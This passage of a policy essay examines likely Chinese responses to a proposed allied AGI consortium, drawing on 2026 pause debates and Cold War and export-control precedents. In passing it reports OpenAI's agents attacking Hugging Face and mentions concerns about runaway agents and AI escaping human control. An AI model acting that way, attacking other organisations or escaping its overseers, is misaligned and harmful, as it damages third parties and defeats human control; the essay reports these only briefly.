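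In June 2026 Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier development together, subject to verification. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out that the company had filed for a stock-market listing three days before the call and released two new models five days after it. The Center suggested that a reputation for safety would help Anthropic's share price and that a pause would protect it from newer competitors.

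The centre also raised practical objections. Companies can train models covertly inside private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm. The Pentagon had just agreed to put eight technology companies' AI on its classified networks, which would make inspection harder still. Negotiating a pause might also take so long that the models it covered would be several generations old.

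Much of this scepticism comes from the United States. The centre quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun against Anthropic. Chinese scholars could dismiss the proposal without invoking containment, because Anthropic's American rivals had already made the arguments against it.

The calls grew louder after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the industry, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Amodei's essay followed in September. This time the Chinese government itself responded, with the foreign ministry condemning fearmongering. The Global Times said in an editorial that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The Los Angeles Times'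 *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society on the question facing Beijing of what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power.

Chinese readers aren't hostile to Amodei's warnings themselves. The influential WeChat account AI Era summarized his January 2026 essay on the dangers of advanced AI faithfully and earnestly, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). The Global Times attacked the September essay as containment, but that essay combined its warnings about AI with a call for continued restrictions on chip sales to China.

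The American government had also made Beijing no offer. The proposal that Chinese officials rejected came from a company, and Washington had already rejected it. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). Five days later Trump played down calls for his administration to intervene.

### How the reactions divide

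The one clear Chinese call for a national AGI project predates all these American proposals. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China treat AGI as the present-day equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Zhu made the proposal as a member of the national political advisory body, which can suggest policies but not adopt them.

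| Reaction | Who | How near to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a national AGI project | Zhu Songchun, in 2023 | Adviser and head of a state-backed laboratory |
| Dismissal as marketing or disguised containment | Global Times, Fudan centre | A Party newspaper, a university |
| Call for cooperation on safety | Ding Xuexiang, foreign ministry, several Tsinghua contributors | From the top leadership to universities |
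| Silence | No known official reply to the commission's AGI recommendation | Not applicable |

Calls for cooperation are the most common Chinese reaction, but they are mostly general statements. When Chinese commentators respond to a particular American proposal, they more often question the motives behind it. Some do both, as the foreign ministry did in September.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, makes the most substantial case for working together. She argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments will find it harder to tell an accident from an attack, so the two countries need a way to tell each other what has happened. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants both countries to assess shared dangers such as runaway agents and AI that helps terrorists seeking biological weapons. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Huang Tiejun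 and Zhou Bowen, who head state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai respectively, among the Chinese scientists most vocal about AI risk.

Qi Haotian of Peking University is more pessimistic, though he writes about military AI rather than AGI. He expects that neither country will show weakness and that each will be pushed to match the other's new deployments. Both could succeed in the race and still end up less secure. Yet he denies that this is a security dilemma, because both governments want to shift the balance in their own favour. His argument supports the provocation view's prediction of a spiral, but not its assumption that China is peaceful and acts out of fear.

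This evidence comes from only about a dozen people and institutions, many of them at two universities. Scholars who meet Americans regularly are also more likely to favour cooperation, and the Tsinghua centre has held 14 rounds of AI talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. The centre does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, so officials probably read its work. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that much of the academic debate on AI governance seems to have had limited influence on policy. Anyone advising the military to match an American AGI project would also be unlikely to publish that advice.

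### Whether China is racing to AGI

Americans who want an AGI programme often justify it by saying that China is already in the race. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) called the evidence behind the commission's version of this claim "threadbare". Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and nobody seriously disputes that they are trying. The dispute is over whether the Chinese state is directing the country's resources towards building it first.

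China's published plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for carrying out AI+ in full and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Measures for AI in manufacturing followed in January 2026.

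Lu says that China's strategy documents never explicitly put forward the concept of AGI. He describes a Chinese approach that treats AI as general infrastructure, which improves as more of the economy uses it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that in practice local officials control much of the support for AI companies, and that their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. An official with those targets has more reason to fund a robot factory than a long and uncertain training run. The Wire China likewise finds "no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type Project for AGI".

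However, there is also evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it the next month. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal.

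DeepSeek, whose founder aims to build AGI, is now partly state-owned. Graylin and colleagues report that it has no conventional business model and that its valuation is based on the assumption of long-term state support. They also found that training frontier models in China still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips rented through partners abroad, while Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by linking 8,192 of them into one system. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) estimates that Chinese models are roughly two to three months behind American ones, compared with six months or more in other estimates.

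A small gap between American and Chinese laboratories shows that the Chinese ones are fast, but not that the state has ordered them to reach AGI first. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", a fairly modest standard, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The argument that a consortium would provoke China depends on Chinese leaders fearing that AGI would be a decisive weapon. If they share the laboratories' definition, they have less to fear from coming second.

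A shortage of computing power and capital could explain some of China's interest in applications. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that this shortage had forced Chinese companies to look for savings in how they design and run their models. A country that can't carry out the largest training runs has good reason to play down their importance. If this explanation is right, China might start racing toward AGI if it had more chips, with or without an allied consortium.

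Two facts count against that explanation. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip, Chinese companies ordered few, although a government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably have taken every chip it could get. Chinese laboratories also increasingly earn money by running models for foreign customers, which uses computing power that a crash programme would keep for training. Beijing may be planning for a longer race on domestic chips. On present evidence, though, Chinese companies are racing to AGI, while the state helps them keep up but cares more about applying AI than about reaching AGI.

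Chinese priorities on AI may be shifting. In the summer of 2026, Graylin and colleagues found Chinese regulators concerned mainly with controlling information and largely uninterested in AI escaping human control. By September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and in October the publication covered new Chinese export controls on AI. A government that restricts exports of its technology probably sees it as a strategic asset, which could make a state AGI project easier to justify later.

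### Whether any proposal changed Chinese policy

Most of the American proposals came shortly before some Chinese step on AI. In each case there is a better explanation than provocation.

| American proposal | Chinese step soon after | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's AGI programme, November 2024 | Ding's warning at Davos, January 2025 | Premier Li Qiang had stressed AI safety there a year earlier |
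| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | Politburo study session on AI, April 2025 | DeepSeek's success that January |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI+ plan, August 2025 | The government had launched the AI+ initiative in 2024 |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Measures for AI in manufacturing, January 2026 | They put the AI+ plan into practice |
| Calls to slow down, June to September 2026 | Version 3.0 of the AI safety framework, September 2026 | A standards committee updates the framework every year |

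China's steps also count against the provocation argument. At the April 2025 session, Xi told the Politburo to make China more self-reliant in AI and to concentrate on applications. The AI+ plan resembles the Genesis Mission in promoting AI for scientific discovery, but it came out three months earlier. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report from the China-based World Internet Conference proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI risks in the same month as the Genesis Mission.

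American diplomacy has had a more visible effect. A Biden administration official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave proposals for AI safety talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. It agreed after repeated requests, once it saw that the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that it had little to lose by talking. The official has some interest in claiming credit, but the talks did take place. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that they then lapsed for two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue.

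No American proposal has produced a traceable change in China's pursuit of AGI. This counts against the idea that announcements alone provoke Beijing, but it is much weaker evidence about how China would react to a working consortium. The commission could only advise, *Superintelligence Strategy* was a paper by three private citizens, and the Genesis Mission is aimed at science. None of them brought several governments together to build AGI. American measures that took effect have influenced China more. An essay from the Harvard Kennedy School argues that export controls gave China an acute "sense of urgency" about building its own technology.

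Scholars don't necessarily expect urgency to lead to a Manhattan Project. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, predicts that more American pressure on Chinese models would reorganise the contest around a worldwide open-source ecosystem, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. That would be closer to a coalition than to a crash programme. But Zhu, who has links to the state, already proposed a Chinese crash programme in 2023, and a funded consortium would give him a far better argument for it than the commission's report did.

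## How the Soviet Union answered the Marshall Plan and NATO

Two Western projects of the early Cold War had both money and foreign partners, unlike the American AGI proposals. In 1947 the United States offered to help pay for Europe's recovery, and in 1949 it founded NATO with eleven other countries. By 1955 the Soviet Union led an economic organisation and a military pact of its own.

### An invitation the hosts hoped Moscow would refuse

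George Marshall, the American secretary of state, said in a speech at Harvard on 5 June 1947 that the United States would support a joint recovery plan if the Europeans drew one up. History of Government's *What's the context?* (2017) puts the aid at $12 billion between 1948 and 1950, of which Britain received $2.7 billion. Marshall said that his policy was not aimed at any country, and the offer did not exclude the Soviet Union.

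*New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) draws on newly opened Soviet files to show that Stalin took the plan seriously at first. The Soviet ambassador in Washington warned within days that he could see the outlines of a Western European bloc. But the economist Yevgeny Varga told Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that America was heading for a depression and had to lend money abroad to get rid of its surplus goods. If Varga was right, Moscow could hope for loans on easy terms. On 22 June Molotov encouraged Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to take part, and he brought a delegation of more than 100 people to Paris for talks with the British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault.

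Bevin and Bidault had invited Molotov largely for show. The French Communists were strong, and openly barring Moscow could have caused a political crisis in France. Both ministers privately told the American ambassador that they hoped the Soviets would refuse. In London, American under secretary of state Will Clayton agreed with British ministers that the plan could start with Western Europe alone. Soviet intelligence had sources in the British Foreign Office, and Molotov received a summary of the London meetings early on 30 June, less than a week after they began. The summary included an agreement to oppose German reparations to the Soviet Union from current production.

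The Paris talks broke down over the form of the plan. Britain and France wanted a common body that would examine each country's needs and resources and coordinate the aid. Molotov was willing only to collect national requests and send them to Washington. In early July he accused the Western powers of splitting Europe into two groups of states and walked out.

An honest invitation might have failed too. Molotov's instructions of 25 June, written before he learned about the London meetings, were to oppose a unified plan that would hold back Eastern Europe's industry. Parrish thinks the instructions left room for a deal, while Narinsky thinks they ruled one out. The intelligence report probably removed any chance of a deal.

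Forethought's proposal to later invite China into a consortium carries the same risks. Beijing could reject a sincere invitation because of the conditions attached, as Molotov might have done. If the founders secretly hoped for a refusal, Chinese intelligence might well find out.

### Poland and Czechoslovakia fall into line

The Marshall Plan's appeal to the Soviet Union's neighbours seems to have alarmed Stalin most. On 5 July Moscow asked the communist leaders of Eastern Europe to send delegations to the next Paris conference, denounce the plan there and leave with as many other countries as possible. On the night of 6 July it told them to delay their replies, and the next night to refuse. Poland and Czechoslovakia clearly wanted the money, and the communists did not fully control either country's diplomats. Moscow could not be sure that a Czechoslovak delegation would walk out when told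 to.

Czechoslovakia had already accepted the invitation, and its communist prime minister, Klement Gottwald, said his cabinet would not reverse the decision. On 9 July a Czechoslovak delegation flew to Moscow, where Stalin told it that going to Paris would be "a break in the front" and that he considered the matter "a question of friendship". The cabinet withdrew its acceptance two days later. Foreign Minister Jan Masaryk, who was not a communist, reportedly told friends he had come home "a lackey of the Soviet Government". Poland refused on the evening of 9 July, although its president had told the American ambassador that morning that the government was still undecided.

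The historian Benn Steil dates the start of the Cold War to Moscow's cable of 7 July, according to Military History and Heritage Victoria. That date may be too exact, but the cable did lead most of Eastern Europe to join the Soviet Union in refusing the Marshall Plan.

### From trade agreements to Comecon

The Soviet Union began with the cheapest measures, a series of trade agreements it signed with East European governments in the summer of 1947. Western observers called them the Molotov Plan, but they resembled the Marshall Plan less than the name suggests. As Parrish notes, bilateral agreements had been turning the region's trade towards Moscow since 1945. The Soviet Union also had little to give. It had lost 27 million people in the war, was suffering a famine, and was still taking reparations from Hungary, Romania and its occupation zone in Germany.

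In late September nine communist parties met in Poland and founded the Communist Information Bureau, or Cominform. Stalin's lieutenant Andrei Zhdanov told them the world had divided into two camps. Early drafts of his speech did not state this explicitly, which Parrish takes as a sign that Soviet leaders were improvising an answer to the Marshall Plan. But Stalin had already discussed a new organisation of communist parties with the Yugoslav leader, Tito, in 1946. The Marshall Plan therefore probably explains the Cominform's timing and aggressive tone better than it explains the idea of creating such an organisation.

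Moscow took a similar complaint to the United Nations that month. In *Vyshinsky Speech to U.N. General Assembly*, the deputy foreign minister calls the Marshall Plan "an attempt to split Europe into two camps". China's warnings about bloc confrontation sound similar.

The Cominform disciplined Communist parties more effectively than it obstructed the Marshall Plan. Zhdanov attacked the French and Italian parties for relying on elections, and within weeks violent strikes broke out in both countries. The strikes pushed both governments to the right and closer to the United States.

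The Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, or Comecon, followed in January 1949. Its founders were the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. For years it did very little. Its council did not meet between November 1950 and March 1954, and its members did not sign a charter until 1959. Members continued to trade mostly through bilateral agreements.

The Soviet bloc existed in 1950 even though Comecon was doing little. Soviet troops and communist parties held the bloc together, so Moscow hardly needed a working economic organisation. A new Chinese-led organisation could also start weak and become important later, but Comecon is poor evidence that it would, because China lacks the control over its partners that the Soviet Union had.

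The United States was also restricting trade with the East in these years. Borhi's (1991) study of Hungary describes how Washington came to treat economic policy as part of national security. It embargoed goods and technology it considered strategic and wanted Western Europe to do the same. This makes it hard to tell how much of the Soviet turn inward was a response to the aid programme and how much to the embargo. The same problem would arise with a consortium that also cut off China's supply of chips.

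### The dispute over who divided Europe

Parrish describes the events of 1947 as a tragedy. The Americans mainly wanted to prevent economic collapse in Western Europe, but Soviet leaders could not distinguish that from an attempt to take Eastern Europe away from them. His account is close to the spiral model. He also thinks Stalin hoped for a limited understanding with the West until that summer.

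Parrish's best evidence is the mild Soviet reaction to the Truman Doctrine. In March 1947 President Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey and promised to support free peoples against "totalitarian regimes". His speech was much more hostile than Marshall's, yet Moscow kept negotiating and the Soviet press response was fairly moderate. Marshall's speech led to a complete break because it came with an offer large enough to tempt governments in Moscow's sphere. China's sharper reaction to the remote-access rule than to the San Francisco Declaration fits the same pattern.

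In *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy?*, Cox and Kennedy-Pipe (2005) put more of the blame on Washington. They argue that the United States designed the Marshall Plan partly to draw Eastern Europe away from Moscow, and that this made a full communist takeover of the region "more or less inevitable". They think the takeover might have lost momentum if the Americans had run the programme more flexibly.

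In *The Marshall Plan as Tragedy*, Trachtenberg (2005) replies that the United States had in practice accepted Soviet control of Eastern Europe and was not surprised when Stalin kept his neighbours out of the plan. Trachtenberg thinks the cooperation Stalin wanted was aid without conditions, which no rival would have given him. He sees the events of 1947 as a natural result of what had come before, and the Marshall Plan as only one part of a bloc system that took years to develop.

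Bischof (2005), in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?*, points to two developments that began before Marshall's speech. Britain and the United States had merged their occupation zones in Germany in January 1947, a major step towards dividing the country. In Hungary, the communists had already forced Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy into exile. Bischof also complains that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe offer no new Soviet documents to show that Stalin was ready to make concessions.

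The Hungarian objection is strong, and it also weakens Parrish's account, which includes Nagy's removal in the crackdown after the Marshall Plan. Parrish himself says that communists already dominated Poland, Bulgaria and Romania. Czechoslovakia fits the provocation argument best, because it kept a real coalition government until the communists took power in February 1948. Hungary may fit in part, because its delegate told the Cominform as late as September 1947 that the country's future was undecided.

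The Marshall Plan therefore probably made Stalin tighten his control sooner and more harshly, but he already had much of that control. Historians could not establish this with more certainty because most of Stalin's foreign-policy papers were still closed when they wrote. If a consortium had a similar effect on China, it would speed up plans Beijing already had. That would still be provocation, but a weaker kind than critics of a consortium usually have in mind.

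### NATO and the Warsaw Pact

NATO's founders signed its treaty in April 1949, after the communist takeover in Prague and during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. Both Soviet actions were partly responses to Western plans for Europe, and both helped persuade Western governments that they needed an alliance. To that extent the spiral model describes the period well, though it is less good at explaining the timing of the Warsaw Pact.

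| Western step | Soviet-led organisation that followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall's speech, June 1947 | Cominform, September 1947 | Three months |
| Marshall's speech, June 1947 | Comecon, January 1949 | 19 months |
| NATO treaty, April 1949 | Warsaw Pact, May 1955 | Six years |
| Greece and Turkey join NATO, February 1952 | None | – |
| West Germany joins NATO, early May 1955 | Warsaw Pact, 14 May 1955 | Days |

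Moscow protested when NATO was founded but did not create a rival alliance, even when NATO admitted Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, in 1952. It formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955, when NATO admitted West Germany, which was rearming. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in the war that ended ten years earlier. Center for History and New Media's *The Warsaw Pact* describes the pact as a response to NATO's decision on Germany.

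In 1954 Moscow proposed a security treaty for all of Europe and suggested that it might join NATO. Late that year it warned that it and its allies would organise their own joint defence if the West went ahead with German rearmament. The Warsaw Treaty included a clause that would end it if an all-European security treaty came into force.

*A Chance for Peace?* (Roberts 2008) treats Soviet diplomacy from 1953 to 1955 as a campaign to end the Cold War. A reviewer of Roberts's work in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XIV 28* is more suspicious, and warns against taking Stalin's 1952 proposal to reunify Germany as anything but propaganda. Whatever Moscow's motives were, its main objection in 1954 was to German rearmament, which the West could have delayed or limited without dissolving NATO.

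The Soviet Union began responding to Western military plans long before it formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955, six years after NATO's founding. In 1949 it already had defence treaties with most of its satellites and troops in several of them, so a joint pact would have added little. In January 1951, with a war under way in Korea and the United States pressing for German rearmament, Stalin told East European leaders to expand their armies greatly.

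The government in Moscow had also changed after Stalin died in March 1953. *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, from the Journal of Cold War Studies, emphasises how quickly Soviet foreign policy changed afterwards. We can't know whether Stalin would have founded the Warsaw Pact in 1955, or whether his successors would have waited until then if they had been in power in 1949.

The new leaders also had other uses for a pact. *Why did the Soviet Union create the Warsaw Pact in 1955* mentions growing unrest in Eastern Europe and Moscow's hope of negotiating with NATO as an equal. The day after the Warsaw signing, the four occupying powers signed a treaty restoring Austria's independence. Moscow had justified keeping troops in Hungary and Romania as necessary to supply its forces in Austria, so it needed a new justification. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Collective security Eastern style Badge*,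 the pact put its members' armies under Soviet command and obliged them to help maintain Soviet control over the satellites. Wilson Center's *Marking 50 Years of the Warsaw Pact* reports that historians who met for the pact's fiftieth anniversary also found that it had become a tool for coercing its own members.

West Germany's entry into NATO is still the best explanation for the timing of the Warsaw Pact, which was formed in May 1955, but it doesn't explain all of the pact's purposes.

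### How much of this applies to China

The biggest difference between the Soviet Union then and China now is that Stalin had satellite states. He could make Czechoslovakia give up Marshall Plan aid within days because its leaders thought they had no choice. China has no occupying army in any partner country. If it wanted other governments to give up American technology, it would have to offer them something better, and it has few advanced chips to spare. The Soviet precedent therefore gives little reason to expect a Chinese bloc to form quickly.

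China would also lose more from a closed bloc than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union traded little with the West in 1947, so it lost relatively little by dividing Europe, whereas the United States, the European Union and Japan are among China's largest trading partners. But that trade also lets China retaliate in a way Stalin could not. It can withhold minerals from a consortium's members without the help of allies, as it did from the United States after the chip controls. China's economic ties therefore make a rival bloc less likely but direct retaliation more likely.

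China has no close equivalent, either, of the buffer states that Stalin considered essential to his security and feared losing to the Marshall Plan. An allied consortium that offered AI services to Pakistan or Laos would annoy Beijing but would hardly expose China to invasion. Taiwan is the obvious exception. Admitting it to a consortium could have an effect like West Germany's entry into NATO, turning a grouping that Beijing disliked but tolerated into one that it felt it had to answer. Forethought's decision to leave Taiwan out therefore looks sensible.

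The lesson about invitations still applies despite these differences, because it doesn't depend on satellite states or trade. A rival can see a formally open offer as hostile if the terms threaten something it values, or if it learns that the hosts want it to refuse. The lesson about specific threats probably applies too, though it rests on a few cases with other possible explanations. It suggests that a consortium's embargo, military plans or choice of members would matter more to Beijing than the announcement of its creation.

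The wartime atomic project, which Aschenbrenner holds up as a model for allied work on AGI, is a closer precedent than the Marshall Plan or NATO, neither of which was a joint project to build a decisive weapon. Britain and the United States hid the project from their Soviet ally, but Soviet spies inside it kept Stalin informed. Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, he turned his small existing atomic programme into a crash effort. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It used captured German scientists and uranium from Eastern Europe but shared control of the project with no one. This was a faster national effort, rung 2 on the response scale, and it began years before the Soviet Union had a formal bloc.

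## When China has joined Western clubs and when it has built its own

China's dealings with Western-led groups are a better guide than Stalin's to how it would respond to a consortium. Its longest record is with export control regimes, informal groups of supplier countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. Each member enforces the rules through its own laws.

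| Regime | What its members control | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | Nuclear exports for which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires international inspection | Member since October 1997 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | Nuclear goods and technology, on stricter terms, plus related dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses) | Member since 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km or deliver any weapon of mass destruction, and their technology | Applied in 2004, not admitted |
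| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Not a member; five rounds of talks, 2004 to 2008 |
| Australia Group | Goods useful for chemical and biological weapons | Not a member; six rounds of talks by 2021 |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on one page that China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2004, and on another that it joined in May. The group agreed to accept China at a meeting in Gothenburg on 28 May, according to China Daily's *China joins nuclear group* (2004), so the June date may refer to a later formality.

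### Joining the nuclear groups

The United States spent nine years getting China into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Wolf (2004), then the State Department official in charge of nonproliferation, described this effort to Congress in *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but American companies could export nothing under it until the president certified China's behaviour. In 1995 the United States offered to put the agreement into effect if China took certain steps, such as joining either the NSG or the Zangger Committee.

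China was supplying a reactor to Pakistan, so it chose the Zangger Committee over the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). NSG members may sell nuclear equipment only to countries that let international inspectors into all their nuclear facilities, which Pakistan did not do. The Zangger Committee had no such rule.

China then copied the NSG's rules without joining it. Its negotiators said drawing up a list of dual-use goods would take too long, and an American official pointed out that the NSG's list already existed in Chinese. The Chinese negotiators replied that they couldn't slavishly copy others. Wolf says the list China released the following spring matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

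By 2002 Chinese officials were asking how the NSG treated contracts signed before a country joined. The rules let new members complete them, so China could join and still supply Pakistan with a second reactor. Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, reports that China's legalistic use of this exemption angered many NSG members. Wolf had assured Congress that China's nuclear customers would not be a problem, but in 2010 China agreed to supply two more reactors and claimed that the same exemption covered them, which Washington disputed.

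Membership therefore required China to give up little and promised access to American reactors. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, gives most of the credit for China's change of policy to American rewards and threats, and he repeats the argument in a later book, *Reluctant Restraint*. But he finds that American pressure more often sped up changes already under way than forced China into new ones. It worked best when Chinese officials accepted the rule itself. It also mattered whether the bureaucracy could carry out a promise and what else China wanted from its foreign policy. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example, Beijing wanted to repair its reputation and its relations with Washington.

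China's arms control bureaucracy improved partly through contact with Americans. Around 1980 it had only a few scattered officials. Over the next two decades, American scientists held exchanges with Chinese scientists, and American foundations paid for research programmes in China. By the late 1990s, China had specialists who could draft export rules and argue for them inside the government.

Johnston's *Social States* puts more weight on this kind of contact. It describes how diplomats absorb a group's habits by copying others, by seeking status and avoiding embarrassment, and sometimes by changing their minds. Johnston studied Chinese diplomats in four forums, including the Conference on Disarmament and the talks on a nuclear test ban. None was an export control regime, and China already had a seat in all of them. His argument suggests that a consortium without China would lose one means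 of influencing it. Wolf made the same point in favour of admitting China, whose officials would regularly hear the views of 40 other governments.

### Missiles and missile defence

Seven wealthy countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to keep missile technology from other countries, including China. Medeiros found that few Chinese policymakers accepted the regime as an international norm. Many also tied China's restraint to American arms sales to Taiwan, a link that Washington rejected. China made promises under threat of sanctions and then interpreted them narrowly.

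China nevertheless applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. Zaborsky thinks it hoped to resume launching American satellites and perhaps get a place on the International Space Station. That October the members declined to admit it because of doubts about its record, according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. They didn't consider the application the following year, and in April 2026 NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed it as under review.

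China kept export rules modelled partly on those of the Missile Technology Control Regime and held five rounds of talks with the regime. It didn't respond by founding a missile club of its own. This is weak evidence about how China would react to an AGI consortium, because a rival missile club would have been pointless. An export control regime works by persuading sellers to hold back, and a seller outside it can simply sell. An AGI consortium would make something valuable, which would give a country outside it much more reason to build its own.

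American missile defence is a closer parallel because Chinese officials saw it as an attempt to eliminate their nuclear deterrent. Medeiros finds that the American plans of the late 1990s pushed China away from arms control agreements it had begun to support. China proposed and drafted a treaty against an arms race in space. In July 2000 the Shanghai Five (China, Russia and three Central Asian states) declared that transferring missile defences to Asia would be destabilising, which the group had not specifically addressed before. China also tried to build a loose coalition to defend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States left the treaty anyway in 2002.

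Beijing thus looked for partners when it feared for its deterrent, as the provocation argument predicts. But those partners gave it only diplomatic support, and it continued to modernise its nuclear forces by itself.

### Contesting the rules and copying them

China has criticized exclusive clubs less when it hoped to join them. Until a few years before it applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it called the export control regimes exclusive and discriminatory. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, China's 2003 white paper on nonproliferation dropped that criticism and treated the regimes as models. In December 2021, when China had still not been admitted to the Missile Technology Control Regime, another white paper called for the regimes to have more diverse members and opposed "discriminatory approaches" (China Daily's *China's Export Controls* (2021)).

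That month China also took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, where it sponsored a resolution urging states to lift unnecessary restrictions on the peaceful use of technology in developing countries. The white paper said the resolution reflected the international community's common interests, but 53 states voted against it and 32 abstained, while 78 voted in favour (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 26 countries that co-sponsored the resolution with China, including Russia, Pakistan and Cuba.

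Only about 40% of the UN's 193 members voted for a non-binding text. China would probably find a similar number of countries willing to condemn an AGI consortium, but fewer willing to give anything up to oppose it.

China had meanwhile been building its own export controls. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear goods and lets Beijing retaliate against countries that it thinks abuse export controls. In October 2025, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) cited the law when it announced its most ambitious rules yet in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025).

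The notice covered certain magnets and other materials made outside China, along with parts that contain them. A foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export such an item to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. A $10,000 component with $10 worth of the listed metals would need a permit. The ministry would normally refuse permits for military users. It would decide case by case on items for making advanced chips (14 nanometres or smaller) and for developing AI with potential military uses.

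This was the first time China had applied its export controls to trade between other countries, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. The method was American. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of three American rules:

- the *de minimis* rule, which covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled content;
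- the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with controlled technology;
- the 50% rule, which extends restrictions on a listed company to its affiliates.

China suspended the October rules within a month, as part of the truce between Trump and Xi. It has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Beijing keeps some restrictions during such pauses. While its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended, exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explains in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

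A consortium that included the main makers of chips and chipmaking machines would be unusually exposed to rules like these. China could delay the consortium's suppliers and then drop the rules in return for concessions.

### A bank and a space station

Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013. China already belonged to the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, but its share of the votes in both was far below its share of the world economy. The Obama administration doubted that the new bank would be well run and worried that it would conflict with the existing ones, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

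Washington urged its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It said they would have more influence if they pressed together for higher lending standards from outside, Pinsent Masons reported. Britain applied anyway on 12 March 2015, and a White House official accused it of "constant accommodation" of China. France, Germany and Italy soon followed, according to the Stimson Center. In Global Finance's *Beijing & Washington Heat Up Over New Development Bank*, Rod Wye of Chatham House argued that European members would do more good inside, by diluting China's share and improving the bank's governance.

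The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. China holds about 26% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. The bank attracted American allies because members had to contribute money but did not have to side with China, and they kept their seats at the World Bank. The AIIB is therefore good evidence that China can found a popular institution but poor evidence that it could form a bloc, because a Chinese bank that lent only to countries that left the World Bank would probably have had few European members.

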